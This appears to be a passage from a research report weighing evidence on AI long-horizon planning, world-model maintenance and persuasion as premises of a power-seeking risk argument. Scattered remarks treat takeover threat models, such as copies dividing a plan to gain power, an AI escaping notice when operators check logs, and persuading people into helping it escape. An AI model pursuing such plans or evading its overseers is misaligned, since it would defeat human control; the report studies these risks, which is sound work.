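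METR responded with a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some are much longer, and some require judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is still about 3.6 months. The human times in the new set are mostly estimates, which makes the newest horizons less certain than the old ones. Timing several professionals on a task that takes weeks would be very expensive.

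*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The horizons also depend on how the data are analysed. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

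Each doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult tasks were for AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked on the chart. The recent growth lies outside this flat region, so the finding is no reason to dismiss it.

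### Planning or skill at software?

METR tries to choose tasks that can't easily be split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes another fault. Doing this well requires remembering what has failed and choosing the next step accordingly, which is a form of planning.

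A task can take a person a long time without requiring much planning. People type slowly and have to look things up, while a model may already know the answer and write the whole program in one go. A two-hour task for a person may then be only a few steps for a model, and a rising time horizon could partly reflect better knowledge. Comparing tasks that take people equally long but involve different numbers of dependent steps could help separate planning from knowledge. A model whose main weakness was planning should do much worse on the tasks with more steps.

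The tasks also leave out some of the hardest parts of a long project. Each has a clear goal, includes everything the worker needs, and produces results that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people and less obvious measures of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored much lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. It also found that time horizons in other areas, including maths and robotics, grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length.

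Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that the measure makes sense for very long projects. Companies routinely divide a year-long project into pieces that each take a few weeks, whereas an hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people. If every long project were a collection of shorter ones, an AI system with an 80-hour horizon might already be able to work on projects of any length. Some copies could divide up the work and others could do it, keeping careful records so that no copy had to remember the whole project.

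If long projects could be divided into short tasks, a system could carry out a year-long plan long before its measured horizon reached a year, which would matter for the capability premise. Cotra suspected that this wouldn't fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. A plan to gain power would probably be even harder to divide, because opponents react and a change in one part can make the others useless. Still, it would be risky to assume that a system with a one-week horizon can only pursue one-week plans.

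### Work without an answer key

Simulated businesses test sustained work more directly, because the individual steps are easy. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance after it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule, and models rarely recovered. The models could do each part of the job, so what they failed at was keeping it going. These results date from early 2025 and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

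More recent tests use real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

METR's judgment tasks had similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers assessed them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mythos 5 had shown a related weakness in June, when it chose poor measures of success and prioritized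 the wrong information on an open-ended research task.

Long-horizon planning requires judgment about which target to pursue when nobody has specified the goal in detail, because a system that works efficiently for a month towards a badly chosen target has not planned well.

OpenAI measured how often its agents completed research tasks that staff had delegated to them, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures:

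| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a rough time horizon for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. By this estimate, agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. Each curve is fitted to only two points, so the 80% figures are especially uncertain. Staff also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better suited to the agents.

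Even the 2.2 hours is far below a working week. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and they take longer than staff who know the project. A job that METR counts as eight hours might take an OpenAI researcher two. Another possible reason is that some delegated tasks are impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's measurements are therefore the better guide to how much ordinary research an agent can be trusted with, though the gap doesn't show that METR's are wrong.

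### Predicting horizons from general capability

If long-horizon planning follows the general factor, a model's overall capability score should predict its time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this with a regression on models that had both. The relationship has the form

log₂(time horizon) = *a* + *b* × capability

so each additional point of capability multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Forecasters use lines like this to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested, or whose horizons are too long for its tasks.

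The estimates depend heavily on the slope. GPT-5 has an index of 150 and a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If, for illustration, the horizon doubled every five points, a model with an index of 170 would have a horizon of about 37 hours. The estimate would be 73 hours if the horizon doubled every four points, and 23 hours if it doubled every six.

Few models are available to settle which slope is right. The METR data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed in October 2026 covered only 26 AI systems, so the 2025 regression can't have included many. Release date also confounds the relationship, because newer models have both higher capability scores and longer horizons, and 26 systems spread over several years allow few comparisons between models of the same age. The index also includes software benchmarks, which makes some correlation with METR's tasks almost inevitable.

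*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared predictions of this kind with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. Differences between METR's tasks and office work explain some of the gap, and it would be smaller at 50% success. Still, it is a good reason to use the regression only for METR-style tasks. General capability may well predict how long a program a model can write but be a poor guide to how long the model can work reliably on a real project.

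### The forecasting record

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 3 from the public.

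On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for December and nearly matched those of the experts and superforecasters. If the ratio between the two horizons has stayed about the same since then, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of nearly eight hours. That would be more than double any of the medians, and close to the eight-hour mark that the median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. This is only a rough check because the new tasks aren't directly comparable with the old ones, but the gap is large enough that the forecasts still look too low.

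In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed it would be over 100 hours. The November figure of about a working week is well above her first median but still below her revised guess.

Forecasts have erred in both directions. Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours that month. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet.

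Extending the recent trend would have been more accurate than most of these forecasts for 2026, but the trend comes from tasks whose results are easy to check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and maths, where developers can train models against automatic tests, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate a doubling time for them, and one of its researchers, Matt Putz, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

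## Keeping an accurate model of the world

Long plans depend on a world model that stays correct. Suppose an AI system orders parts for a factory, and one of its suppliers stops answering emails. The system's world model has to include the facts that companies sometimes go bankrupt and that the factory stops when parts run out. The system has to update that model by working out that this supplier has probably gone bankrupt, and use it to plan by finding another supplier in time. A system could know a great deal about bankruptcy and still fail to notice that this supplier has closed.

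Researchers have proved mathematically that planning over many steps requires a world model, in the sense of a model that predicts what each action will do. It is much less clear how well AI systems keep their world models up to date, because researchers have only recently begun to test this and their tests are hard to compare. Researchers also use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that it can refer to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict how an environment will change.

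### Why planners need a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. A table giving the probability of each next state, for every state and action, would be a complete world model, because anyone who had it could simulate the environment.

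The proof assumes that these probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it has at least two actions and doesn't choose between them at random.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability *q*, this one must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)*q*, where δ is its failure rate. If that holds for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

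√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.3 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. If the failure rate is 90%, the error is at most 0.2 and 0.02 at those depths. So even an agent that usually fails must have a good model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose someone wants to know how often pressing a button calls a lift, and a robot is very good at getting around the building. They tell the robot to press the button 20 times, and let it choose between two versions of the goal with its first action. It succeeds if it starts with action A and the lift comes at most *k* times, or starts with action B and the lift comes more than *k* times.

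If the lift comes 30% of the time, the chance that it comes at most 5 times is 42%, and the chance that it comes at most 6 times is 61%. A perfect robot chooses B when *k* is 5 and A when *k* is 6. The questioner raises *k* from 0 and notes where the robot switches, which here is 6 out of 20, giving an estimate of 0.3. In general, a perfect robot switches at the median number of successes, which is within one of 20 × P, so bets on more attempts give more precise estimates. A robot with a failure rate of 50% might take the worse bet when the two are close, but in this example it could only switch at 5, 6 or 7. Nobody has to let the robot press the button, because its first action shows which bet it has taken.

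The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants next, but not how likely that is. If two buttons are equally likely to bring the lift, pressing either is the best choice whether the lift comes 1% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

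The researchers also tested the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. For the agents with the most training, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. These results support the method for extracting a model, but they aren't independent evidence that planners acquire world models, because the researchers built these agents with one.

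### What the theorem means for separability

The theorem implies that any agent capable of this kind of planning has a world model, so multiplying the probability of long-horizon planning by a separate probability of having a world model would count the same doubt twice. A system could still have a world model without planning, as Drexler's translator would. Richens and colleagues stress that they proved the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

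The required model can also be poor at rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could be competent at most goals and badly wrong about something that almost never happens, such as its operators checking a particular log file.

Real agents also don't see the whole state of the world. The factory's ordering system, for example, has to infer a supplier's condition from its emails. Say that 2% of suppliers go bankrupt, that a bankrupt one never replies, and that a healthy one ignores 10% of emails. After one unanswered email, the probability of bankruptcy is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or 17%. After two it is 67%, if healthy suppliers ignore emails independently. A system that forgot the first email would still estimate 17%. *Latent State Design for World Models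 under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes an agent's memory as an approximation to the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose at random. However, the goals in this version refer to the true state of the world, so an agent might achieve one without knowing that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result can fail. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about how one state leads to another.

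*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires agents to do well only on average, and proves that they need memory when part of the world is hidden. Suppose two situations look identical now, but the better bet in each is different and depends on what happened earlier. An agent that remembers the history can pick a bet with a 90% chance of winning, but one that can't tell the situations apart will win only half the time on average. However, different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so an agent's choices don't generally reveal the full table of probabilities.

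An agent may also have to work out which environment it is in. For example, two office buildings might have identical corridors but fire exits at opposite ends. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both buildings must have different memories in each when it reaches the corridor. An agent therefore also has to maintain its model when information is hidden, although hidden information weakens the guarantee that the model is accurate.

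Other assumptions are harder to relax. The bets in the original proof require an agent to try the same thing over and over, but a company can't launch the same product 20 times. The proof also assumes that the state of the world can change but its rules can't, whereas a new law or a rival's new strategy can change what an action does.

The theorem covers only agents that are competent at a wide range of goals, which is perhaps its biggest gap. As Nayebi notes, no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never require. A model could do very well on the tasks people give it and still have a faulty picture of the world.

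### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models suggested was legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

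Legal turns are a weak test, though. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. For a harder test, the researchers took pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination ahead, and checked whether a model accepted the same continuations for both. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with another legal one chosen at random.

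| Routes in training | Agreement on continuations | Valid trips, no detours | 1% chance of detour per turn | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with distances varied at random | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Without detours, the models look equally good. But the ones trained on shortest routes had seen few examples of being off course, and after a few forced turns they could no longer navigate. This is consistent with the theorem, because they were competent at only a narrow set of trips. The model trained on random routes handled detours much better, although the map that researchers reconstructed from its directions still contained impossible streets. The results show that a model can score well without an accurate map, but they are weak evidence about current models because all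 of these models were tiny by today's standards.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describe a similar problem in a model of planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict orbits accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little more to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy for a model that had learned Newton's laws, but its predicted forces were badly wrong and implied a different law of gravity for each subset of the data.

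They also tested models of the board game Othello by training them on many small, invented tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the pieces. A model that represents the board should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same position. Instead, the models tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same legal next moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with planets to how the model received its data. The model got each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to show that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring positions. When they used ordinary numbers instead and added some noise in training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces.

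So this failure isn't a fixed limit of transformers. But the researchers knew what the right answer looked like when they chose their changes, and the last change may not help agents on long tasks. A planet's next position depends only on its current position and velocity, but an agent that could see only the last few minutes of a three-week project would forget what it had promised people in the first week.

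### Keeping track of events

Several benchmarks from 2026 test more directly whether AI systems can keep a world model accurate. In *World Agent* (2026), a model maintains a simulated world and must update a record correctly after each event in a continuing story. Separate tasks test whether it can predict how a world will develop from incomplete information, so researchers can distinguish a model that loses track of the present from one that can't foresee what comes next. *WorldLines* (2026) tests robots in surroundings that both people and the robots themselves change, and found that searching a plain-text history of past events wasn't enough.

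The most informative experiment is in *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), which gives simulated robots long missions where tasks change and actions sometimes fail. One copy of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, kept track of the mission while a second copy chose the actions. The pair did worse than a single copy working alone. But when the researchers gave the second copy an accurate record of the mission, it did better than the single copy. The model could use an accurate record but not produce one, which suggests that trouble keeping track of the mission was part of what held it back.

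Training on the benchmark raised the share of long missions that Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model, completed from 1.6% to 32%, and the share of very long ones from zero to 30%. A model's poor results before such training are therefore a bad guide to what it could do after some training. But the researchers trained it on whole missions, so this doesn't show that developers can improve maintenance separately.

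### Learning an unfamiliar world

An agent in a new environment has to build a model of that environment before it can maintain the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with simple video games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and what counts as winning. *Schema* (2026) describes 25 public games with 183 levels, and another 110 games that the organisers keep for their own evaluations and for competitions.

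The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people playing for the first time. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For each completed level, the agent gets credit of

weight × (human actions / agent's actions)²

with a small bonus allowed for beating the human. In a game with six levels, completing the first four at human speed would score 10/21, or 48%. Taking twice as many actions would cut that to 12%.

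Results have changed quickly. *Twin* (August 2026) reports that a strong frontier model scored 7.8% when it played directly and 61.1% in an off-the-shelf coding harness, which is software that lets a model do things like write programs and save files. By October, well-designed harnesses had saturated the public games, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026).

However, the public games are not a very good test of exploration. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) found that strategies with no intelligence could make some progress in all 25, and that repeating one action at the same corner of the screen would beat its own agent in 18 of them. Scores on the private games would be much better evidence.

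What makes the games hard is also unclear. *Twin* attributes this to hidden rules and especially hidden goals, since an agent can check its beliefs about the rules with every move but may not find out what winning requires until it wins. *DiG-bench* (2026), which has models play text games with and without being told the rules, also rewrote several ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Its results suggest that some of the difficulty comes from interpreting the images. The jump from 7.8% to 61.1% doesn't settle this, because a model that can write programs may use them to read the screen as well as to work out the rules.

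### When notes can replace memory

The harness results also show that a model doesn't have to do all the maintenance itself. People with poor memories can run complicated projects if they keep good notes, and the same may be true of AI systems. But notes can preserve mistakes. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes how an agent that misunderstands a game at the start may reinforce that misunderstanding with every later action.

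Errors in notes build up over many steps, as errors in carrying out a plan do, unless something corrects them. Let *e* be the chance that a correct entry becomes wrong at a given step, and *c* the chance that the system finds and fixes a wrong one. In the long run, the share of entries that are wrong is

*e* / (*e* + *c*)

If *e* is 1%, a system that catches 10% of its errors at each step will have about 9% of its entries wrong, and one that catches half will have about 2%. Good checking can therefore make up for fairly frequent errors, however long the task is.

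*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this kind of checking. A manager keeps the record and chooses the next piece of work, and a copy of the model with no memory of earlier steps carries it out. An auditor with read-only access then checks the result, and only facts it has confirmed go into the record. The system improved performance on several benchmarks.

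An agent with a complete history still has to work out what is true now. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents keep an explicit estimate of the current state of the world, along with what they still had to find out and do. This approach had the best overall results on all four benchmarks with each of the three language models tested.

A test of a model without tools may therefore badly understate what a deployed system can do. The replacement works best when the system can check the facts, though. An auditor can open a file and see whether the code runs, but it can't look up whether a manager has become suspicious. A system trying to gain power would depend on facts like the manager's suspicion, which people might be hiding on purpose.

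### Whether there is a trend

METR's time horizons provide comparable measurements of many models over several years, but no similar series exists for maintaining an accurate world model. *World Agent*, *WorldLines* and *MAGMA-Bench* all appeared between June and October 2026, and each has its own simulated world and scoring method. ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen very fast, but the rise reflects better harnesses as well as better models, and some of it may come from developers' familiarity with the public games. Extrapolating those scores would therefore be a poor way to forecast how well systems will cope with environments that nobody has prepared them for.

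A forecast of long-horizon planning can partly fill the gap, since systems that reliably complete long projects in changing surroundings must be keeping track of those changes, with or without notes. But most of METR's tasks take place in software that changes mainly when the agent changes it. Rising time horizons are therefore good evidence that models keep track of code, but much weaker evidence that they keep track of people who react to them, as strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense would require.

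A more useful measure would be the number of events a system can follow before its record contains an error that affects its plan. Researchers could run the same test on each new generation of models, with and without external notes, and include scenarios in which people change their minds or conceal things. Until there are a few years of these results, forecasters need a much wider range of dates for world-model maintenance than for long software tasks.

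## Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than the other three abilities, because researchers can ask people what they think, have them talk to a model, and then ask again. In experiments with thousands of people, AI systems have changed more minds in short written conversations than expert human persuaders have. Developers can make a model more persuasive without making it larger or better at planning. But shifting people's views on a policy by ten points doesn't in itself give a system power over them, and the evidence that a system could gain power this way is much weaker.

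### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model whose instructions are to win them over, and rate the statement again. The researchers randomly assign other people to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is

average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

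If the averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. That could mean everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80.

The control group matters because people's answers vary even when nobody tries to influence them. Suppose that people with no strong view give a random number between 40 and 60 each time, and that the model always argues against the first answer. It will argue for a higher number with someone who starts at 42 and a lower one with someone who starts at 58. Their second answers will average 50 even if the model's arguments have no effect, so it will seem to have moved people by 5 points on average. People in a control group drift back towards 50 in the same way, so comparing the two groups removes the error.

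### Scale and post-training

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers then compared each model's effect with the computation used to train it, leaving out the versions they had trained to persuade. They fitted

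effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(training computation)

so *b* is the gain from a tenfold increase in scale.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

When post-training was the same, larger models were reliably more persuasive. Models that companies had post-trained in their own ways showed no reliable trend. The interval for these models is wide enough to include a gain of 1.59, so scale may still help them, but differences in post-training were large enough to hide it. For example, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, although the latter two had probably used several times as much computation.

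The March 2025 version also beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, and the two are thought to be the same size. On the trend for all models, gaining 3.5 points from scale alone would take about 160 times as much computation (10^(3.5/1.59)). A forecaster who tracks only computing growth could therefore miss a large jump in persuasion between two versions of the same model.

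### Training persuasion without the rest

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive directly. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to act as a reward model, which scored each possible reply by how much it was predicted to change the other person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the highest-scoring one.

This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

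A rough formula shows when choosing among replies will work. If the persuasiveness of the 12 candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of them will on average be 1.63σ better than a typical one. The reward model's predictions are imperfect, so if they have a correlation of *r* with the truth, the expected gain is

1.63 × *r* × σ

A chatbot whose candidate replies are nearly identical has a small σ, so it has little to gain from the method. This may explain why the method added only 0.6 points on average to models from the leading developers, whose replies the researchers suspected were more consistent.

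This experiment is the clearest evidence that developers can improve one of the four abilities without improving the others. The small model's own parameters stayed the same, so it can't have become better at writing software or recognising a test.

However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the full system relied on a much larger model's ability to judge what would change someone's mind. A system built entirely from small models might have gained less. The result is still good evidence that persuasion can improve separately, but it isn't evidence that persuasion requires no general ability.

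It also does not show that developers can leave persuasion out. All the frontier models mentioned above moved people by more than 8 points, though none of their developers is known to have been trying to build a good political campaigner. Showing that a system can be excellent at research but unpersuasive would require a different experiment, in which training reduced persuasion without reducing research skills.

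### Against expert human persuaders

Carlsmith's standard for advanced capability is the best humans, so comparing models with ordinary people isn't enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with several groups of people, none of whom could paste in prepared text. Participants weren't told whether a person or a model was trying to persuade them.

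The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose which policies to argue about, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other groups included the winners of a persuasion tournament and professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
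|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, review which of their own conversations had worked, and see what it would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly. Even the most persuasive individual was estimated at 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI.

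The researchers then tested whether the advantage extended to behaviour. Participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

The canvassers were typing to strangers, which isn't how they normally work. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also a small decision, but it's harder to dismiss than a change on a rating scale because people gave up real money.

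### Is it persuasion or fast typing?

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to messages of about the same length and made it wait as long as a person would, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 from a coached debater. It made about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 under the restrictions. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, there was no clear difference in persuasive effect between AI and people.

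The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had found similar results. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence increased their effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than storytelling or appeals to moral values did. Giving them personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, though this trend can't continue indefinitely. At that rate, losing 25 claims should have reduced the restricted AI's effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2.

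The explanation isn't settled. The restrictions changed both message length and delay, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that the instruction to use information helped some models and hurt others. It raised the share of people who switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5's side from 17.4% to 20.3%, but cut GPT-5's share from 20.4% to 11.0%. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive, but those that urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, were more persuasive. In those conversations, the persuasion could have come first, since a model may suggest a petition to people who already seem convinced.

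If the explanation is right, AI wins mostly by supplying more information faster. The worry in the risk argument is usually about a system that understands people well enough to get them to act against their interests, which seems rather different from quickly supplying many facts about rail policy.

In one respect the difference doesn't matter, because an AI system trying to influence people wouldn't have to type slowly and could hold thousands of conversations at once. Similarly, a calculator is better than a person at arithmetic even though it would lose its advantage if it had to use pencil and paper. Even the restricted AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, so the AI didn't win just by making many poor arguments.

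The claims also don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. But telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive.

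But speed should matter less when the listener has time, expertise and something to lose. An engineer deciding whether to give an AI system access to a server can check its claims overnight and ask a colleague. The 2026 experiments offer only a hint of this effect, with the AI leading people by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is modest, but knowing more than average about a policy is very different from being professionally responsible for a server's security.

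Manipulation may also be a separate skill. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) studied Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Its success also differed between public policy, finance and health, and between countries. Skill at changing opinions about transport policy may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a model could talk someone into a bad investment, let alone into helping it escape.

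### Does persuasion follow general capability?

If persuasion followed the general factor, the most capable models would be the most persuasive. Chen and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of seven frontier models on immigration and the minimum wage, with 19,145 participants. The ranking was much the same in both experiments, with Claude models first, GPT and Gemini models in the middle, and Grok 4 last. In the second experiment, conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 led 18.7% of people to change sides, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5, 14.7% for Gemini 3 and 11.8% for Grok 4.

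This order differs from the one general capability would suggest. The researchers quote analysts who described Gemini 3 as the largest jump in performance since OpenAI's o3, yet it came third. The order is also uncertain. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are more precise, Claude's lead over Gemini could be due to chance, and only its lead over Grok is clear. With a plain instruction to persuade, GPT-5 came first, so the ranking depends on the wording of one instruction and is weak evidence about an underlying ability.

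Despite the ranking, Chen and colleagues concluded that recent gains in general capability had made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that frontier models were more persuasive than campaign adverts, whereas an earlier study with an older Claude model had found no significant difference. On immigration, talking to an AI led 20.3% of participants to switch sides, compared with 13.5% for watching an advert. But the newer models also had different post-training, so this comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from general capability or post-training.

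Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so it provides a rough baseline for comparing the other companies' older and newer models. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points to 6.0 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini's lead grew from 1.4 to 2.9 when Gemini 3 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT went from 1 point behind to 3.8 ahead when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. These gains only weakly support the idea that persuasive ability rises with general progress, because the two experiments assigned people to sides of the argument differently and the margins of error are large.

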